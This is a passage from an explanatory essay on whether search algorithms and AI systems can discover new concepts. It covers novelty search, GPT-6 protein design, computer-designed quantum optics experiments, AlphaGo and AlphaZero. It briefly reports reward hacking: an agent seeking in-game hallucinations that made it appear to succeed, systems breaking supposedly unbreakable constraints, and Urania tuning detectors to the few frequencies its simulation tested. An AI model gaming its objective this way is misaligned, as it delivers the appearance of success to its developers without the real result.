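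Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman would probably reply that the engineers, not the circuit, recognised the radio. In their view, an organism has its own goals because it has to keep itself alive, whereas a machine's goals come from its makers. That difference is real, but the bacteria that evolved to use citrate didn't recognise a new use for a promoter either. If finding a use requires recognising it, neither natural selection nor the genetic algorithm can find one; otherwise both can. Even if a bacterium is already an agent because it has to eat, the copying error that moved the promoter didn't depend on what the bacterium needed.

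The argument is more persuasive for a program that runs entirely inside a simulation, because people wrote the whole simulated world. But they rarely know everything their rules permit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour from machine learning research. In some, systems broke constraints that their developers had thought unbreakable. One agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game because they made it appear to succeed.

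However, if nobody can list the uses of a thing, nobody can write an objective that rewards each of them. A search that rewards only the uses people have thought of may discard the others.

### Searching for difference

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tried evolutionary search without the usual objective. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The standard search scored each robot by how close it was to the goal when its time ran out. The harder of their two mazes was deceptive, because it had dead ends a short straight-line distance from the goal, while the real route first led away from it. A robot in one of those dead ends scored well, and any descendant that set off along the real route scored worse until it had gone most of the way.

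Their alternative, novelty search, ignored the distance to the goal. It noted where each robot finished and compared that point with the finishing points of other robots, both current ones and an archive of earlier ones. If x is the new finishing point and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest others, the score is their average distance from x:

ρ(x) = [d(x, μ₁) + … + d(x, μₖ)] / k.

With k = 3, a robot whose neighbours are 1, 2 and 3 units away scores 2, and one whose neighbours are 20, 30 and 40 units away scores 30. Once many robots have finished in a dead end, another that finishes there scores almost nothing, and the search spreads into the rest of the maze.

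In the harder maze, the search that rewarded closeness to the goal succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 39. Lehman and Stanley also tried choosing each generation's parents at random, which succeeded in 4 of 40 runs, so rewarding closeness to the goal was no better than having no objective. All three searches used the same robots and maze, and differed only in how they scored the robots.

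This result is striking, but the maze suits novelty search. Lehman and Stanley counted robots as different if they finished in different places, and where a robot finishes is what matters in a maze. The walls also limited how many places a robot could reach. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, novelty search usually failed too, because a robot could keep finding new places to finish outside the maze. Proteins are more like the open maze, because almost any change to a chain of amino acids makes it different, and most of the 10¹³⁰ chains are probably useless.

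*Why greatness cannot be interpolated* sets out a 2024 definition of open-endedness that is meant to separate interesting difference from mere difference. The definition comes from a team led by Tim Rocktäschel of Google DeepMind. An open-ended system produces things that are both novel and learnable to some observer. They are novel if an observer who stops learning at any moment finds later products harder and harder to predict. They are learnable if seeing more of the history makes the products easier to predict. A stream of random numbers isn't open-ended because studying it doesn't make it easier to predict, and a ticking clock isn't because it soon stops being surprising. The definition depends on the observer, though, and doesn't explain how to build such a system.

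### The case against objectives

Stanley draws a much broader conclusion than the maze alone could support. He argues that ambitious goals are nearly always deceptive, because the stepping stones to them do not resemble the goals themselves, so a search that selects for measured progress discards the stepping stones it needs. *why greatness cannot be interpolated*, which Jeremy Budd and Tim Scarfe wrote largely under his influence, gives the example of YouTube, which began as a video dating site. Cisneros (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*, adds that objectives are hard to write. A walking robot should not fall over, but a rule such as "head not touching the ground" covers only some of the ways it could fail. He also observes that most evolutionary algorithms leave out an important part of natural evolution, because they have an explicit measure of fitness and hard-coded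 primitives.

Stanley's favourite evidence is Picbreeder, a 2007 website where visitors repeatedly chose an image from a set of variations on their previous choice. They could also start from images that others had published. Small neural networks generated the images and evolved through these choices. One line of descent led to a skull, though Stanley says the people who picked its early ancestors "were not thinking about skulls". Somebody liked a symmetrical shape, and its descendants stayed symmetrical. In the final network, changing one parameter opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made an eye wink.

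Stanley and his colleagues then trained the same kind of network directly to reproduce a Picbreeder image. The picture was almost identical, but the network's internal structure was tangled and had no such neat controls. This result is more relevant to the objection than the skull itself. A control for the mouth is closer to a concept than a picture is, because it is a reusable part that nobody asked for, and training the network to match the picture did not produce one.

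However, people made all the selections on Picbreeder, so it shows what evolving networks can produce with human taste guiding them, not what a machine can produce alone. Training towards a fixed objective also doesn't always produce tangled representations, since the family-tree network of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams was trained that way and still formed units that clearly represented generation and branch of the family.

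Budd and Scarfe use Stanley's argument to criticise current AI. They say that building on an idea requires understanding how it came about, as the skull's network preserved the symmetry of its ancestors. In their view, language models take ideas from an enormous store of text without this understanding, so what the models produce is derivative. They cite research by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who compared language models with simple rules that predict the next word from the few before it. The rules matched a small model's predictions 78% of the time on simple stories and a larger model's 68% of the time on Wikipedia. Budd and Scarfe concede that the rules describe the predictions without explaining them. They also point out that a person who had to follow such rules for four words out of five could still, with some effort, write a creative story.

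Two other results in the essay bear on unlistable uses. GPT-4 did better than people at thinking up unusual uses for ordinary objects, which counts against the view that algorithms can't find them. It did slightly worse than people at making such uses work, for example in a puzzle about heating a pizza in a hotel room with tools that included an iron, foil and a hairdryer. Budd and Scarfe take this as a sign that coming up with ideas is only half of creativity. That seems right, but GPT-4 is a model from 2023, so its slightly worse result is weak evidence about what AI can do now.

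Dharna and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion to Stanley's. They say that search driven by a reward can create new knowledge, because it keeps whatever earns a high return even if no person has ever done it. In 2017, for instance, the poker program Libratus, whose objective was simply to win, beat champions with unusually large "overbets" that were not then part of top-level play.

The citrate experiments also complicate Stanley's argument against objectives. Bacteria that had to live on citrate or starve evolved to use it within 100 generations, while Lenski's, which had glucose, took more than 30,000. A fixed objective worked very well there because the right mutations were within reach and any progress helped the bacteria immediately. In the maze it failed because early progress looked like failure. Whether an objective blocks discovery therefore seems to depend on the steps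 between the starting point and the goal, which people often can't know beforehand. An objective also can't help someone who hasn't yet thought of the goal, and the broth contained citrate for decades before anybody ran Lenski's experiment.

### Protein design with GPT-6

Protein designers usually know the goal. They want a molecule that sticks to a particular target, for example to block a signal that causes disease. Specialised biology models usually do this work. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose language models could do some of it by reasoning and writing code.

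The main test concerned minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed shapes to fit them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the model approached IL-7Rα, a target that is part of an immune system receptor. The model first proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences for the shapes and helped choose which candidates to test. The company Onava made the proteins and tested them in the laboratory.

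Of 322 designs, 35 bound their targets, or 10.9%. The Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) breaks the figure down:

| Target | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |

More than half of the successes came from one target, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how the model would do on a new one. RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, achieved 19% in its original paper, according to 凤凰网, though the two figures come from separate experiments. Both rates are far above chance. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak estimated that about one in 10¹¹ random chains of 80 amino acids would bind ATP, a small molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP is a very different target, but the gap is so large that luck can't explain a success rate of one in nine.

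In a second experiment, GPT-6 models wrote new sequences for existing structures. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound. They also redesigned fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, and 179 of 272 (66%) still bound. Both rates are much higher than the 10.9% for minibinders, as expected when the starting structure is known to work.

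The twenty amino acids, the targets and the goal of binding were fixed in advance. The work produced new molecules, and the model partly determined how to look for them, because it wrote its own search programs. But the molecules do a familiar job, and the concept of a protein that works by binding to a target is much older than GPT-6. It is also hard to say how much GPT-6.2 contributed to the success with minibinders, because it designed the shapes while other models supplied the sequences. In the second experiment, GPT-6 models wrote sequences for shapes that already existed. As oaoage points out, the work does not demonstrate design from start to finish, and binding is only one step towards a drug. Later tests would have to show that a protein is stable and safe, does not act on other molecules and has the intended effect in the body.

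## Quantum optics experiments designed by computer

In quantum optics, which studies light one particle at a time, the ingredients are fixed even more literally than in proteins, because experiments are built from equipment that a laboratory already owns. In 2014 Mario Krenn, a doctoral student in Vienna, wrote a program called Melvin to search for new ways of connecting this equipment. One of its designs seemed to do more than its parts allowed, and researchers worked out why and drew a general method from it.

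### What Melvin was given

Melvin's task was to produce entangled photons. A photon's wave can twist as it travels, and physicists describe the twist by a whole number. In the entangled state |0,0⟩ + |1,1⟩, each of two photons may turn out to have twist 0 or 1, but the two always match. The plus sign stands for a superposition, in which both alternatives remain open until someone measures the photons. This entanglement is two-dimensional because there are two alternatives. The state |0,0⟩ + |1,1⟩ + |2,2⟩ has three, so it is three-dimensional. The same kind of superposition with three or more photons, all matching, is called a GHZ state, after the physicists Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger.

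Krenn, Malik and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments*, gave the program these parts:

- Crystals turn laser light into pairs of photons.
- Beam splitters either reflect a photon or let it through.
- Mirrors redirect a photon and reverse its twist.
- Holograms add a whole number to the twist.
- Dove prisms shift the phase of the photon's wave.
- Parity sorters separate even twists from odd ones.

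Melvin placed parts at random along six light paths and calculated the result by algebra, with each part acting as a substitution rule. Let a[ℓ] be a photon in path a with twist ℓ. A beam splitter where paths a and b meet replaces a[ℓ] with (b[ℓ] + i·a[−ℓ])/√2 and b[ℓ] with (a[ℓ] + i·b[−ℓ])/√2, where i is the square root of −1. If a[3] and b[−3] arrive together, the result is

½(b[3] + i·a[−3])(a[−3] + i·b[3]) = (i/2)(a[−3]² + b[3]²).

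The terms with one photon in each path cancel, so both photons always leave by the same path. This well-known quantum effect follows from the rules without anyone programming it separately.

The objective was a pass-or-fail test, which a design passed if three photons were all entangled, as strongly as possible, whenever a fourth detector also registered a photon. There were about 10¹⁵ possible set-ups. In 150 hours on a laptop, Melvin found 51 designs for different kinds of entanglement, including the first feasible design for a three-dimensional GHZ state. Some of its methods were odd. For example, it had no filter for dimming a beam, so it used a beam splitter to discard half the light.

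Melvin could also store a successful design and use it as a single part. In a second task, it looked for set-ups that move photons through a cycle of states, such as 1 → 2 → 3 → 1. Without stored designs, it found no cycles of three or eight steps in 250 hours. With stored designs, it took 90 minutes on average to find a three-step cycle and three and a half hours to find an eight-step one.

Krenn and his colleagues were building several of the designs in 2015. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) credits Melvin with a dozen new experiments in laboratories around the world.

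### Ten dimensions instead of nine

For one search, Krenn allowed Melvin two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. He assumed that nine dimensions were the limit, because three alternatives for each pair make 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. A week later the program had found a state with ten, which he told Dharna and colleagues "should have been completely impossible".

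The program's calculation was right, but Krenn had assumed that each crystal would emit one pair. Four photons can also appear when one crystal emits two pairs and the other emits none. In Melvin's design, the paths coincided so that nothing revealed which crystal had produced the photons, and the choice of crystal became one more property to entangle. Like the evolved circuit that worked as a radio, this design had been in the search space all along, though Krenn had not expected it.

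After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn found that the technique came from a 1991 experiment by Zou, Wang and Mandel, which he had not known about. In that experiment, a pair of photons comes either from one crystal, into paths a and b, or from another, into paths c and d, so its state is |a,b⟩ + |c,d⟩. The experimenters line up path b with path d, which replaces b with d in the state and gives |a,d⟩ + |c,d⟩ = (|a⟩ + |c⟩)|d⟩. The photon in d no longer carries information about which crystal it came from, so the other photon is in a superposition of a and c.

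Krenn's team combined this with a change of twist. Suppose a crystal emits an unentangled pair, |0,0⟩, and a device then adds 1 to the twist of each photon. A second crystal emits |0,0⟩ into the same paths. If nothing reveals which crystal a pair came from, its state is |1,1⟩ + |0,0⟩. The pair is entangled, although neither crystal makes entangled photons, and each further crystal can add a dimension to the entanglement. The team published the method in 2017 as "entanglement by path identity".

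Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that none of the co-authors had invented the paper's theoretical idea and that they "just analysed what the computer has shown to us". He also said that nobody had previously connected Mandel's technique with entanglement, but this is a little too strong. *Quantum Indistinguishability by Path Identity* (2021) traces the method to three works of the early 1990s. In one of them, Hardy proposed making entangled photons by shifting a property of one pair and merging the paths, much as in the example above. The new part was the extension to many photons and many dimensions.

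The method has since proved useful in the laboratory. *Entangling independent particles by path identity* (2024) describes an experiment that entangled two photons from separate sources. The standard method starts with two entangled pairs and jointly measures one photon from each, but this experiment needed neither the entangled pairs nor the joint measurement.

### Detectors as points, crystals as lines

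The team also counted the ways of combining one, two, three and four photon sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. They looked this sequence up in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and found that it came from graph theory, the study of points joined by lines. The sequence in effect counts the possible schedules for a tournament of 2, 4, 6 or 8 players in which everybody plays in every round and each pair meets once.

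*Quantum Experiments and Graphs* (Krenn, Gu and Zeilinger, 2017) showed how to represent these experiments as graphs. Each detector is a point, and each crystal is a line between the two detectors that its photons reach. The smallest interesting example has four detectors, a, b, c and d, and six crystals, one for each pair of detectors. A laser illuminates all the crystals, and the experimenters keep only the runs in which every detector registers a photon.

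Two crystals must fire to produce four photons. There are 15 ways to choose two crystals out of six, but in 12 of them the two lines share a point, so one detector gets two photons and another gets none. That leaves three ways of pairing up all four points. Devices between the crystals give each pairing a different twist:

- a–b and c–d give |0,0,0,0⟩.
- a–c and b–d give |1,1,1,1⟩.
- a–d and b–c give |2,2,2,2⟩.

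Nothing reveals which pairing occurred, so the photons are in the superposition (|0,0,0,0⟩ + |1,1,1,1⟩ + |2,2,2,2⟩)/√3, a three-dimensional GHZ state. Dividing by √3 makes the three probabilities add up to 1. In graph theory, a perfect matching is a set of lines that touches every point exactly once, and each perfect matching here contributes one term to the state.

The graphs also revealed a mistake. Some of the team had written that three layers of three crystals would produce a three-dimensional GHZ state of six photons. But the graph has a fourth perfect matching, made of one crystal from each layer, which adds the unwanted term |1,2,1,2,0,0⟩.

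Graph theory explains why no other arrangement of this kind avoids the problem. A GHZ state requires perfect matchings that share no lines, with no extra matchings. Any two of these matchings together form closed loops. If there were more than one loop, taking one matching's lines on one loop and the other's on the rest would make an extra matching, so a single loop must run through every point. A third matching then adds lines across the loop. Some of these lines and parts of the loop always form an extra matching, unless there are only four points, in which case the two lines across the loop already use every point. The method can therefore produce two-dimensional GHZ states of any size, but three-dimensional ones only with four photons.

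The proof assumes that unwanted terms cannot cancel each other. Allowing them to cancel leads to a harder question, the Krenn–Gu conjecture. Mathematicians were still working on it in October 2026, and *Connectivity Bounds for GHZ Graphs* (2026) is one example of that work.

### Theseus

Melvin's designs were hard to interpret, partly because random assembly leaves them untidy. According to Scientific American, Krenn and his colleagues could need days or weeks to understand one. Its successor, Theseus, searches over graphs instead of arrangements of equipment. Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments*, describe the procedure:

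1. Start with every possible line. With six photons and three twists, there are 15 pairs of points and nine combinations of twists for each pair, or 135 lines.
2. Give each line an adjustable weight, which represents the strength and phase of a photon source. The weight of a perfect matching is the product of its lines' weights.
3. Adjust the weights to minimise (1 − F) + α·S. F is the fidelity, which is 1 when the state is exactly the one wanted. S is the total size of the weights, and α is a small constant.
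4. If the result is good enough, delete a line and optimise again. Continue until the program can find no smaller graph that works.

Theseus found 51 of the 81 states in a benchmark in under 15 minutes, whereas Melvin needed 150 hours to find that many. More importantly, the final graph has few irrelevant parts, so people can often see at once why it works.

For example, Theseus found a way to approximate the six-photon GHZ state that, according to the graph proof, cannot be produced exactly. Each wanted matching has weight w, and the unwanted one has weight w³ because it combines three weak lines. The fidelity is therefore 3w²/(3w² + w⁶) = 3/(3 + w⁴), which rises from 75% when w = 1 to about 98% when w = ½. However, weaker sources produce usable photons less often. Krenn and his colleagues could extend this method to more photons and dimensions without running the program again. They argue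 that this meets the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion for scientific understanding, the ability to recognise what follows from an idea without exact calculation. But the researchers, rather than Theseus, met the criterion, using a graph that Theseus had simplified.

Later programs extended the approach. *When AI meets quantum information* (2026) describes Klaus, which uses logic to find the smallest possible designs. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) introduces PyTheus, an open-source successor to Theseus.

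### Gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational-wave detectors such as LIGO use lasers to measure tiny distortions of space. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better layouts in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025). They started with a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters that had up to 463 adjustable parameters. Making a mirror fully transparent effectively removes it, so ordinary numerical optimisation can change the layout as well as the settings.

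Their program, Urania, used about 1.5 million processor-hours and found at least 50 layouts that outperformed Voyager, a planned next-generation LIGO detector, in simulation. The team had already optimised Voyager's settings for each task, so the improvement had to come from the new layouts. The best design for observing the aftermath of neutron-star mergers was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. It could therefore detect events about 4.1 times as far away, in roughly 69 (4.1³) times the volume of space.

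The researchers simplified three designs by hand and worked out the physics. Most of the designs they studied sent laser light into the detector's arms from the sides instead of splitting a single beam at the corner. One also amplified the signal using a new generalisation of the "optical spring", in which light pressure on a mirror acts like a spring. These designs exist only in simulation. The simplified versions initially had too much thermal noise, so the team had to optimise them again. Urania also exploited weaknesses in the objective. When the simulation tested too few frequencies, it produced detectors that were sensitive at exactly those frequencies.

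### Programs for whole families of states

Urania and Theseus return one design at a time. In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024) replaced the single design with a program that takes a number N and returns a design for the Nth state in a family. It is easy to run such a program and see which states it produces, but hard to find a program that produces given states. They therefore generated 56 million examples by running random programs for the three smallest values of N, and trained a language model to reconstruct each program from its three resulting states.

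They then gave the model the first three states in each of 20 families that physicists care about. It solved six families, including two that had no known general construction. One of these describes a row of particles in which no two neighbours both have spin up. Its first three states have 5, 8 and 13 terms, which are Fibonacci numbers. The program adds the same building block each time N increases.

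For another six families, the model's programs produced the three given states but continued differently from what the researchers intended. These programs are not exactly wrong, because three examples can't determine how a pattern continues. For the remaining eight, the model failed to match even the three given states.

### Who made the concept?

According to IQOQI Vienna, the institute where Krenn worked, the program discovered path identity, and the "human part" of the team identified the trick and generalised it. Researchers have since extracted concepts from a chess-playing network in a similar way.

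A defender of the fixed-ingredients objection can accept this account. Melvin returned an arrangement of parts that passed a test. It output the ten-dimensional state because the state met the usual criterion, and only Krenn could see that it was surprising. Melvin could reuse a whole design, but it could not separate the idea from that design and apply it to different equipment. The basic trick had also been in the literature since 1991.

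Melvin's design is good evidence that search can lead to new ideas, but not that Melvin had the concept. The design worked because the photons' origins were indistinguishable, and the co-authors say that they did not think of this themselves. The opposing view is that the idea was therefore already in the design, but by the same reasoning the bacteria that evolved to eat citrate had the concept of promoter capture. A concept has to cover other cases, and it was people who connected the design with Mandel's experiment, extended the method to other states and found the link with graphs.

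The programs of Arlt and colleagues are harder for the defender to explain away. A program that works for every N covers cases beyond the three it was based on, which is a large part of what a concept does. People chose Python as the representation and decided that the program should depend on N, but they did not supply the two new constructions. The model generalised, although people still had to explain why the constructions work and what else they might be used for.

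Newer systems automate more of the work around the search. *Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents* (2025) describes agents that turn a proposed idea into settings for PyTheus and run the search. *Anubuddhi* (2025) presents a system that designs experiments from one-line requests, though all 13 it reports are standard. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* (July 2025) reports that people were still "doing a lot of baby-sitting".

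Krenn and Champion (2026) propose studying how to give machines the traits of successful human researchers. Krenn's experience with Melvin suggests that one such trait is having expectations about results. He discovered path identity because a result contradicted his expectation of nine dimensions, an expectation Melvin did not have.

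## New ideas in Go and chess

Board games are an even stricter test of the fixed-ingredients objection than optics experiments. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The board, the stones, the rules and the objective of winning never change. Unlike the evolved circuit, which could pick up a stray signal from a nearby monitor, a game of Go can take in nothing but stones. Any new idea about Go therefore has to come from the positions the rules allow. A player has about 250 moves to choose from at each turn, and *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) puts the number of legal positions at 10¹⁷⁰.

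### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero choose moves

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became the first to beat a professional Go player, the European champion Fan Hui. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. According to Halina, that version had three main parts:

- A policy network suggests moves. DeepMind trained it on 28.4 million positions from expert human games until it predicted the expert's next move 56% of the time. It then improved by playing millions of games against earlier versions of itself.
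- A value network judges positions by estimating how likely they are to lead to a win. It learned from 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. When the developers took many positions from the same game, the network memorised the results instead of learning to judge.
- A tree search looks ahead by simulating games from the current position.

Each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The program judges that position with the value network and by quickly playing the game out to the end. It then passes the result back to every move on the path, updating each move's average result and the number of times the search has tried it. The next simulation starts with the move that has the highest value of

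Q + c·P·√N/(1 + n).

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability that the policy network gives it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of simulations from this position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high P and for moves the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has run 10,000 simulations and spent 9,000 of them on a move with P = 0.5. That move's bonus is c × 0.5 × 100/9,001, or about 0.006c. An untried move with P = 0.0001 has a bonus of c × 0.0001 × 100, or 0.01c. If the two moves have the same Q, the search tries the unlikely one next. In the real game, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often, because a few lucky simulations can inflate an average.

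AlphaGo Zero, its 2017 successor, learned without any human games. It had a single network for both suggesting moves and judging positions, and it started by playing at random. It improved because the results of each search became training data for the network. For example, suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, but the search tries them 200, 100 and 700 times. The network's new targets for that position are then 20%, 10% and 70%. The result of the game, z, is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and it becomes the target for the network's judgement of the position, v. If π₁, π₂ and so on are the search's proportions and p₁, p₂ and so on are the network's probabilities, training reduces

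(z − v)² − (π₁ log p₁ + π₂ log p₂ + …).

The next search starts from better suggestions and judgements, so it produces better targets. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero uses the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

People gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, a learning method and a network structure, but no examples of good play, so it had no human ideas about Go to recombine.

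### Move 37 and the corner patterns

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press on it from above. Players learn to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. David Silver, who led the project, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. People in DeepMind's London office spent an hour or two discussing what the plan might be. AlphaGo won the game, and Silver says the move is now part of Go knowledge.

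Google put the chance that a human would play the move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo could estimate this because its policy network had learned to predict human moves. Its search chose the move despite that prediction, whereas Melvin, the optics program, had no prediction to override. But AlphaGo used the probability only to decide where to search. The people watching saw that if such an unlikely move was good, something was wrong with their ideas about Go.

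A low probability does not by itself make a move a new idea, since most moves that experts never play are bad. Humans also play such improbable moves. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and it led to his only win in a match he lost 4–1.

In comments published by Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui explains Move 37 by saying that AlphaGo's decisions were free of the tradition and teaching of human play. This isn't quite accurate for the 2016 version, which had been trained on millions of positions from human games, but it fits AlphaGo Zero much better.

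Silver's account of AlphaGo Zero's training is more relevant to the objection than Move 37. Go players learn standard sequences for the corners of the board, called joseki, which people have refined over thousands of years. Silver says that during 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero found all the joseki that humans play. It later dropped some of them for sequences that people did not know. Professionals now study the new sequences and play them in top competitions.

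Like BACON's rediscovery of Boyle's law, the rediscoveries were new only to the program. They also suggest that human players had found something real about the game and not just a set of habits. The later sequences were historically new, and a corner sequence can be reused in many games. Silver describes self-play as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of one another, each changing what the program tries next. All the sequences were legal from the start, but the policy guiding the search kept changing.

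### How professional play changed

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined what happened to human Go after these programs appeared. It used more than 5.8 million moves professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game.

To measure quality, they had KataGo, a later superhuman program, choose its own move in every position and estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so if KataGo's move gives a 55% chance and the player's gives 52%, the player scores 97. To measure novelty, they found the first move at which a game departed from every earlier game in the data and subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that becomes new at move 10 scores 50.

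The quality of human players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Novelty had been falling, as expected when each game uses up more of the possible openings, but it jumped after the programs arrived. Before 2016, a novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than a familiar one. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which nearly closed the gap.

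The obvious explanation is that professionals memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of these moves rose too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence never seen before, so players could hardly have memorised what to do next. Quality still rose for moves 21 to 50.
- Players also improved in their replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line.
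- Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, dated just before the change, hardly affected the rise in novelty. Most of the new human openings were therefore not copies of those games.

The study can't prove that the programs caused the improvement, or that novelty was the reason for it. It also measures the quality of moves with KataGo, the same kind of program that players were learning from, so a player who picked up its style would tend to score well. But KataGo is far stronger than any human, so a high rating from it is good evidence that a move is good. Players most likely learned something general enough to use in positions that no program had shown them. This would be expected if they had acquired new concepts, though the study doesn't identify any.

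### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Researchers can look for such concepts inside a network. McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that they could read many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. This result resembles the family-tree network's unit for "generation", but on a much larger scale. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, then looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not.

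They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that AlphaZero represents a concept as a direction in its internal activity. When the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, z. A second list of the same length, v, represents the concept. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives v·z, which measures how strongly the concept is present.

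To find v, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a line that it rejected. Let z⁺ₜ be the activity after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ the activity after t moves of the rejected one. The task is to

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … while keeping v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t.

The inequalities require the concept to be stronger throughout the preferred line. For plans that avoid something, the inequalities are reversed. Minimising the sum sets most of the numbers in v to zero, which leaves out irrelevant information. Setting all of v to zero would satisfy the inequalities as written, so a solver also needs a minimum difference between the two sides.

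For example, suppose a network has only three internal numbers. If z⁺ − z⁻ is (1, 0, −2) in one comparison and (1, 0, 1) in another, and the minimum difference is 1, then v₁ − 2v₃ and v₁ + v₃ must both be at least 1. The smallest solution is v = (1, 0, 0), so the concept is whatever the first number measures. The first comparison alone would have given a different concept, (0, 0, −½), so Schut and colleagues compared each preferred line with several rejected ones.

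The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. It is the same kind of problem as Stigler's diet, with a total to minimise and inequalities to satisfy. Ordinary optimisation over a fixed list of numbers can therefore pick out a concept, provided a network has already learned to represent it.

Most of the directions found in this way were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They had started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, to favour knowledge acquired late in training. They then tested whether each concept could be taught. For each one, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that played chess competently but chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and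 tested it on others. It improved more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Choosing students in this way eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The other filter was novelty. The researchers ran human games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and extracted the main directions of activity for each set. They then tried to rebuild v as a weighted sum of k directions from one set or the other. The novelty score is

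(error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games),

and they kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried. The test removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. It is an indirect test, since it shows that a direction is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but not that no player has ever had the idea.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without any name or description of the concept. Finally, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

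| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six points together. White stands better after this exchange because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, and would be losing if the pawn had not moved. Another puzzle for the same concept involves sacrificing a pawn in front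 of White's king, an idea the grandmaster called "not natural".

Schut and colleagues say it isn't clear exactly what these two examples have in common. They describe the concept roughly as exploiting tactical weaknesses for long-term ends, but this description may miss something. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

This is better evidence of a machine-made concept than Melvin's designs, because the grouping came from the network. It also applied to positions that weren't used to find it, and it helped another network and possibly some people. However, only four grandmasters took part, and no comparison group studied unrelated puzzles. Looking at any of AlphaZero's stranger moves might have encouraged the grandmasters to consider strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, though they think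 players at this level already look for such moves.

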